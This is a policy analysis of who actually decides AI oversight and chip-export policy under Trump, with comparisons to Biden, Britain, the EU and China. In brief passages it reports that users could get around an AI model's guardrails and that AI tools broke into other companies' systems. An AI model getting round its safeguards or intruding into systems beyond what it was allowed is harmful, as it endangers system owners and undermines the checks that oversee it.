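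The evidence that outsiders influence leaders is weak. Teller had access to Reagan, but Reagan already wanted what Teller was promoting. Many people with access to presidents fail to influence them, and historians seldom write about these failures.

The leader's own interest was strongest in the two cases at step 4, missile defence and ZTE. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that advisers who disagree usually bring the leader options, which leads to step 3, while a leader who already knows what they want may not ask for any. The leader's personality could also matter most in such cases.

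None of the four presidents mastered the technical subject. Each answered a narrower question that could be put in a sentence, such as whether to let the Soviet Union get the hydrogen bomb first, or whether to do Xi a favour. Complexity is less of an obstacle once someone has reduced the subject to such a question, but that person gains a good deal of influence over the answer. Paulson could ask Bush in a sentence whether to rescue the banks, but not which assets to buy, at what price and from whom.

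## Who decides how the United States oversees frontier AI models?

A president can say in a sentence whether the government should test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before companies release them. Donald Trump has done so several times, and his answer has varied. It takes specialists to judge which models to test, what counts as passing and who may use a model in the meantime. In 2026, a handful of Trump's senior officials settled most of those technical questions.

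The table shows the president's score on the involvement scale for each main decision. The low scores are the least certain, because a president's influence can leave little evidence.

| Decision | President's step | Who else shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI safety, October 2023 | 2 | White House staff, Commerce Department |
| Trump's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 2 | Science adviser, "AI czar", national security adviser |
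| Removing the testing centre's new director, April 2026 | 0 on public evidence | Commerce Department, unnamed White House officials |
| Postponing an order on model testing, 21 May | 3 | One adviser and two technology executives |
| Signing a revised order, 2 June | 2 for the aim, 1 for most of the text | Rival groups of officials |
| Blocking two models from the developer Anthropic, 12 June | Unclear, 0 or 1 on public evidence | Treasury and Commerce secretaries, chief of staff, national cyber director |
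| Letting Anthropic release them, 26 June to 1 July | Unclear, 0 or 1 on public evidence | Commerce secretary, testing centre, National Security Agency |
| Choosing early users of new models, June and July | Unclear, 0 or 1 on public evidence | Unnamed officials |
| Testing framework, August | 2 | Treasury and two security agencies |
| Accord on self-policing, 29 September | 2 or higher | Company leaders |
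| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 2 or higher, 4 for the name | Unclear |
| Bringing testing staff under the White House, October and November | 0 on public evidence | Commerce secretary, science adviser, national cyber director |

### From Biden's order to Trump's action plan

Joe Biden left most of the work to the Commerce Department. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. The department could change that threshold, and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the testing guidelines. An AI Safety Institute opened inside NIST soon afterwards. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that the government had to move at least as fast as the technology. Biden set that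 general direction, but staff almost certainly chose technical details such as the 10²⁶ threshold.

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he revoked it on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. Three days later he told his advisers to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 carried the names of Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then his "AI and crypto czar", and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. Under the plan, the testing institute would remain and would examine frontier models for national security risks. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a month earlier. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

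Trump's other main AI order of 2025, signed in December, targeted state regulation. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The order Trump stopped and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned about it early, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The administration drafted an executive order under which developers would let the government examine their strongest models up to 90 days before release.

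Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Fortune (2026) reported that executives he had invited were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), in which one source said that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the order's opponents also had allies on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported the order.

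This is the decision in this record that is most clearly Trump's own. It undid his staff's arrangements, he gave a reason the same day, and reporters at different outlets agree on who lobbied him. It belongs on step 3 rather than step 4 because his advisers were divided and he sided with one camp. He didn't say which aspects he disliked, so he may have known little about the text. The lobbying probably mattered, since he had apparently planned to sign until the calls, but the callers were pushing him in a direction he already favoured.

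Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the change as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The cut addresses his complaint in May, but it isn't clear whether he chose the number himself or his complaint led others to choose it.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), delegated nearly everything else. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.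 Under the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory licence.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Outsiders therefore can't see where the threshold lies, as they could when Biden's order set a public number. The new order also removed Commerce from the lead and made it one of the offices that the three agencies had to consult. The agencies also had to consult Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and, through Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. One industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in AI security. Bessent's early interest in Mythos explains the Treasury's role better than the department's expertise does.

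### Blocking and releasing Anthropic's models

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the administration that users could get around the model's guardrails. Amazon invests in Anthropic and, by one account, was answering an official request for feedback. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and others were meeting about it by Friday morning, 12 June.

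Officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes, and a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the demand came without warning. Fortune (2026) also reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said that Amodei had refused and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

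Lutnick then signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't easily tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

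Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, gave Congress a different account. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISSI. Both accounts can be true, because a call may have prompted a decision that officials then based on a technical assessment. But the letter came three days after the public release, which left little time for a new assessment.

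Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review, because the law didn't require it. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. For this letter, a few senior people conferred at the White House, and a Cabinet secretary signed it. A study like Rudalevige's, which classifies documents by who wrote them, would attribute this letter to the Commerce Department.

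Trump's part on 12 June is unclear. Reporters have named the officials in the meeting and on the calls, and Lutnick signed the letter. Trump could have stopped it, and the officials may have known what he would accept, but neither makes it his personal decision. Unlike an executive order, the letter did not need his formal approval.

Technical staff had more influence over how the models came back. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA said the company's changes weren't good enough, and that it had to make more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the two agencies held real authority at this point, because the officials above them had no independent way to judge the changes.

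On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June Commerce lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to public sale on 1 July. Various agency heads had approved the changes by then. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

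Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared emergency. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the letter took that access away within days.

### Who may use a new model first

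OpenAI faced the same problem, though it received no letter. On 26 June it announced that the administration would decide who got initial access to its new GPT-5.6 model, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said that the government had not hired the experts it needed. His criticism could be partisan, but the software industry's trade association also asked for a formal process.

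Until July, Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for organizations defending their software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. That month, two people told the broadcaster CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from both companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both programmes' member lists then required government approval. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

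That is accurate about the June order but less accurate about the pressure on companies. Kessler told Congress the same month that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. Other developers had also seen Anthropic lose its newest product for nearly three weeks, which gave them good reason to volunteer.

Saying that "the White House" decides is vague, because it could mean Trump, Wiles, or Cairncross's staff. The companies themselves may not know which of them decides.

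### The framework and the accord

The three agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. The tests measure AI models' hacking ability, and the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official who announced the tests gave no details of how the government would score them or report the results. The White House would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

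In June, Trump ordered the framework and set limits on it (step 2). Some of its contents leaked after officials met the companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that exemption. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't check whether Trump chose any of its contents himself.

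Trump was much more visible on 29 September, when he hosted AI company leaders at the White House. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported him saying afterwards that he and the leaders had signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The request fits what he said in May, so the preference for company promises over rules is probably his own. The idea for the reviews may have come from aides or from the companies.

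The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies keep to the accord. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and has worked on AI policy since October, offers a partial answer. He and other officials think outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. This argument is strongest for companies with public shareholders, because those companies could mislead them. It also depends on auditors knowing what to look for.

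### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members include Kupor, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. Accounts differ on who leads it with Clayton. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Ferguson, while *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls Kupor a co-chair.

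Trump has been trying to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and both the task force and the testing centre have adopted his term. Whether he ordered the centre's new name or officials guessed that he would like it, the change shows how quickly a president's known preferences can spread through the executive branch.

Administration officials disagree about what the Force should recommend. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked privately for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. The Commerce Department manages those reviews, although the June order gave it a smaller role, and by October it had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Clayton has to reconcile the two camps, much as he coordinates the intelligence agencies.

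Trump's advisers split over the May order, so they don't all agree on the means, although Kupor says that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else". They may agree on the aim, which Kupor describes as letting nothing hold up innovation and keeping America ahead while finding a safe path. Kupor has suggested that the Force may divide AI regulation among several agencies, and he opposes fixed legislation because he expects it to go out of date.

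The Force has 120 days, so its deadline is in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. By early December 2026 it had published no findings. If its members can't agree and send Trump competing options, he will have to make a step 3 decision, while a single agreed proposal would probably get formal approval. Wiles will influence which happens, since she receives the Force's work alongside the president and already favours some oversight.

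### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI does the testing that much of this oversight depends on. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that he was dropped after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department "decided to move in a different direction". The accounts disagree about which part of the executive branch made the decision, and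 neither attributes it to Trump.

Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term, took the job instead and resigned in July. The Commerce Department said it had always meant his appointment to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

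On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the move towards the White House began with Lutnick, whose own department was giving up control. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this, but said that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from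 his council of science advisers.

Critics fear that officials close to the president will soften or hide test results that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to make these judgements. An informal reporting line adds to the concern, because Congress and the courts can't easily tell who gave an instruction. Others think a small office in a large department gets ignored, and that closeness to the White House could bring prominence and perhaps money to the centre.

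The timing complicates both arguments. The centre stopped publishing before anyone reported the plan to move its staff, so the move can't have caused it to stop, though Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been helping to run it. The hoped-for increase in funding hasn't happened yet. Bednar and Lewis found that presidents seldom invest in agency capacity, and taking three senior people out of such a small centre could reduce its capacity. A larger budget request, or a published report that a leading developer dislikes, would be better evidence than the organization chart.

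## Who decides US chip exports and government dealings with AI companies?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that Jeffrey Kessler runs, writes the rules on which chips American companies may sell abroad. A rule sets a performance threshold, lists the destinations that require a licence, and sets the standard for judging applications. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each one on its merits under "case-by-case review". The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review applications. If they disagree with Commerce, the dispute goes up through three committees of increasingly senior officials, and only then can a department appeal to the president.

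Joe Biden's administration mostly left chip controls to this system. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and weeks later BIS turned that aim into technical thresholds. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China that fell just below them. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a companion rule extended controls on chipmaking equipment, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries and gave the public two months to comment. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Biden appears to have been at step 2 on the involvement scale, because he backed the aim but no public evidence shows that he chose a threshold.

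### The H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, which stopped the sales. Trump's part in that decision is unclear. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued to Trump that selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*). In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences.

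Trump then attached a fee to the sales, telling reporters in August that he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the revenue from China and had settled for 15. That puts the fee at step 4, if his account is right, and the decision to resume sales at step 3. Presidents do exaggerate their role, but the fee is unlikely to have started at BIS, which had no procedure for selling licences. The fee raised little money because China declined to buy the H20, as Engadget's *NVIDIA can now sell its high-end AI chips* notes.

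That autumn Trump also bargained over an export rule with Xi Jinping, as he had over ZTE in 2018. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded with controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, BIS suspended its rule until 9 November 2026 and China suspended its controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Negotiators had prepared an outline of the deal before the meeting, so it is hard to tell whether Trump chose the terms (step 3) or approved them (step 1).

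The H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China if the US government got 25 percent. Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines, stayed off limits. Trump said that he had told Xi about the decision and that Xi had "responded positively". Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that Trump had deliberated with advisers for weeks. According to DW, Huang had long lobbied the White House to relax the controls. Fortune (2025) saw the approval as a sign of Huang's growing power and close relationship with the president.

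No agency had published anything when Trump posted. eeNews Europe pointed out that the post did not explain how anyone would collect the money or who would count as an approved customer. The post gave the price as "$25%", which suggests that no lawyer had checked the text.

The agencies then had to turn the post into law. BIS issued a rule, effective 15 January 2026, that moved chips like the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions for exporters include certifying that there are enough chips for American buyers, having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and guarding against unauthorized remote use.

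The payment became a tariff when Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 percent charge on advanced chips made abroad and shipped through the United States to customers elsewhere, according to TechCrunch's *The US imposes 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 AI chips*. The government probably used this method because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H200 comes from factories in Taiwan but must enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax it as an import.

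Trump's choice of which chip to sell, to which country and at what price fits step 3. It could be step 4 if most of his advisers opposed the sale, but the public evidence doesn't settle that. The conditions on the sale belong at step 0 or 1, but they matter a good deal because BIS can use them to limit how many chips reach China. Beijing can also limit that number, and had told companies not to use American technology, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

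### The November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. But they could rent computing time on chips owned by others, for example in a Malaysian data centre.

BIS released an interim final rule targeting remote access to GPUs on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations there.

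The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a technical agency, issued this rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The likely reason is that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, didn't want it. Caputo and Curi spoke to six people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. By their account, Trump approved action against the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China in May, in August and again on 5 November, but Lutnick and Kessler held it up. In May, Trump and other officials had received a classified memo about Huang's relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a company that officials suspected of diverting chips. US intelligence suspected the employee of being a Chinese agent. BIS published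 guidance on 31 May, but it only confirmed the 2023 licence requirement, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains.

On 5 November, with the affair now public, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the Situation Room. Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, sided with Bessent. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president. He had previously changed Trump's mind in a private meeting, so the others proposed going to the Oval Office that day. There, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

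A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. The story makes Bessent's side look good, and that side may have supplied much of it. It also appeared four days before the rule and doesn't mention it, so the link between the Oval Office meeting and the rule is an inference. But BIS's announcement supports the story, because in it Commerce, the other side of the dispute, said that others had written the rule.

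If the account is accurate, Trump was at step 3 on whether to act, because he heard both sides and chose, and Lutnick would probably have kept stalling otherwise. Trump's role in the rule's details fits step 0 or 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported by late August that work on such a rule was under way, and ten days in November left him little time to shape a long technical text.

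The May and August approvals are harder to classify. Trump gave his approval but nothing happened, so for six months Lutnick had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. He may still have some, because the rule gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026).

The agency's loyalty explains who drafted the rule better than the subject's complexity does. A highly technical subject should have stayed with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has the specialists. Loyalty also matters in Rudalevige's account of executive orders. It isn't known whether Trump himself took the job away from Commerce or Bessent and Rubio arranged it.

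### Why Trump's part in the H200 decision is easier to see

Both chip decisions seem to have depended on Trump, but the evidence is much stronger for the H200. He announced the sale in his own name in a post five weeks before the BIS rule, so he can't merely have approved the agency's text. For the November rule, the evidence that he made any choice comes from unnamed people.

The subject matter explains part of the difference. A president can announce a chip, a buyer and a percentage in one post, but how much computing power counts as "significant" is a question for specialists. Trump did not need to answer it to settle the argument between Bessent and Lutnick.

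Trump also had more reason to publicize the H200 decision than the November rule. The H200 decision brought in money and pleased Xi, whereas the rule restricted Chinese companies shortly before the two leaders were due to meet. Leaving BIS to announce the rule may have let Trump keep some distance from it, though this is a guess about his motives.

The scandal made chip smuggling more salient, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to it. But Trump had reportedly approved action in May and August, before the affair became public. Publicity seems to have done more to help Bessent's side get the decision carried out than to involve Trump. The publicity didn't overturn the H200 policy either. Within a week of the rule's release, Bessent said no further restrictions on exports of older Nvidia chips to China were needed,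 according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and several obeyed within hours. The dispute had begun in the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. No public evidence connects Trump to that policy, so he is at step 0 on it.

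The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of the whole government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on the 26th. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and Hegseth posted his own just over an hour later.

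| Order | Who gave it | Trump's step | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out (27 February) | Trump | 3, probably | Blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic (27 February) | Hegseth | 0 or 1 on public evidence | Struck it down |
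| Anthropic is a supply chain risk under a military procurement law (3 March) | Hegseth | 0 or 1 on public evidence | Struck it down |
| Anthropic is a supply chain risk under a broader law of 2018 (3 March) | Hegseth | 0 or 1 on public evidence | Upheld it |

Trump did not mention a supply chain designation or contractors in his post. Hegseth added both, "in conjunction with" the president's order. They may have agreed on this beforehand, but no public document shows it. Hegseth had already threatened a government-wide ban, but he needed Trump to impose it because he had no power over the Treasury or the State Department. So Trump probably chose an option that the Pentagon had prepared rather than inventing one.

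The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with the company "[p]er POTUS" (the president). Lutnick, by contrast, could hold up the chip controls for months. Trump's order to the agencies was public and simple, and they could follow it by switching off a product. The chip controls needed a complicated rule, Trump had approved them in private, and the department in charge opposed them.

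The Pentagon wrote its reasons after Hegseth's post. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, dated his four-page memo 2 March, one business day later. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with his memo, in which he called the company an unacceptable threat, or with Trump's statement that the government would not do business with it again.

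Judge Rita Lin blocked the first three orders on 26 March. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she stated that the Pentagon could still lawfully move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. Trump was not a party to the case, so she acted against the agencies that carried out his order. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

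A federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, instead upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Neither examined how Trump had reached his decision.

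White House officials discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with Amodei in April, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it, which they could do once Lin had blocked Trump's ban. But the dispute did not end in a contract, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals. It added ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Musk's xAI, to its internal AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

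Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic from the Pentagon's systems has therefore lasted longer than Trump's government-wide ban, although both could still change on appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

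## Do other heads of government decide AI policy themselves?

Few leaders outside the United States could cut a company off from a whole government with one social media post, as Donald Trump did with Anthropic. In Britain, Parliament gives most legal powers to individual ministers rather than to the prime minister. The European Union's national leaders cannot pass laws together. China's party leader faces few legal limits but works largely out of public view. The table places the main AI decisions outside the United States on the involvement scale.

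| Decision | Leader | Step | Who else shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the first global AI safety summit, 2023 | Rishi Sunak, UK | 3 or 4 | Officials, AI companies |
| Founding a British testing institute, 2023 | Sunak | 2 or higher | Technology department, Ian Hogarth |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Keir Starmer, UK | 2 for the aim, 1 for most of the content | Matt Clifford, technology department |
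| Moving the institute to the centre of government, July 2026 | Andy Burnham, UK | 3, probably | Unclear |
| Four "guardrails" for AI, November 2026 | Burnham | 2 | Testing institute, AI companies, MPs |
| Not proposing an AI law, September to December 2026 | Burnham | Unclear | AI minister, business secretary |
| EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024 | European Council | 2 on a few points | Commission, Parliament, national ministers |
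| Enforcing the Act on general-purpose models, from August 2026 | European Council | 0 | Commission |
| Chinese rules on generative AI, 2023 | Xi Jinping | 2 for the aim, 0 or 1 for the text on public evidence | Internet regulator and six other bodies |

### Prime ministers and their chosen files

The best-known account of how prime ministers divide their attention comes from Canada. Savoie's *The Rise of Court Government in Canada* (1999) argues that power had passed from the Cabinet to the prime minister and a few hand-picked "courtiers". His *Court Government and the Collapse of Accountability* (2008) extends the argument to Britain. In Savoie's account, a handful of people informally decide the matters the prime minister cares about, while everything else goes through a slow round of consultation among departments, agencies and outsiders.

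An essay in the magazine Policy Options gives examples of issues that Canadian prime ministers chose to handle themselves. Pierre Trudeau took up the transfer of the constitution from British to Canadian control, Brian Mulroney free trade with the United States, and Jean Chrétien a scholarship fund. Mulroney chose free trade even though trade agreements are among the most technical kinds of policy.

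Savoie's account is hard to test for the same reason as Krasner's claim about presidents. It also treats the leader and courtiers as a single actor, so an adviser may have made a decision it attributes to the "court".

Thomas (2003), in *Governing from the Centre*, calls the picture of one-person rule "a gross exaggeration". He accepts that a prime minister has great control over issues that reach the inner circle, but there is only time for a limited number of them. Ministers run most programmes with little or no direction from above, and some of them are too powerful in the party to push around. Thomas warns that if leaders let operational matters rise to the top, policymaking will move downward, because nobody at the top will have time for it.

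### Sunak's summit and his institute

AI was one of the issues Sunak chose to handle himself. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), he was "the driving force" behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The committee, which vetted jobs for former ministers, was considering whether Sunak could work for Anthropic. Its description is fairly good evidence because a large role in AI policy made the job harder to approve, so Sunak had reason to play his down. The letter doesn't show that the summit was his own idea, so the summit may belong on step 3 rather than step 4.

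Sunak handled the testing institute much as Savoie would expect. He chose to have a body that could test frontier models and left the testing to specialists. In June 2023 he brought in an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to chair a taskforce with an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to both Sunak and the technology secretary and had "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. The institute sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created earlier that year.

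Domestic AI regulation moved slowly under the same prime minister. In March 2023 the technology department published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. The department consulted on it for twelve weeks and responded in February 2024. Sunak was interested in AI as a whole, so the difference suggests that a leader can decide one part of a policy area personally and leave the rest to departments.

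### What his successors did

Starmer cared about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. His technology secretary asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the summit, to write a plan for using AI in the economy and public services. Clifford made 50 recommendations, and in January 2025 the government said it would take all of them forward. Starmer set the aim, but there is little evidence that he chose among the recommendations. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such law had been passed when Starmer left office.

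Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026, had other priorities, namely the cost of living, regional devolution and social care, but he changed who ran AI policy within days. He broke up the technology department and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved AI strategy and the institute to the Cabinet Office. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would house an AI taskforce, and Burnham would have his own AI adviser.

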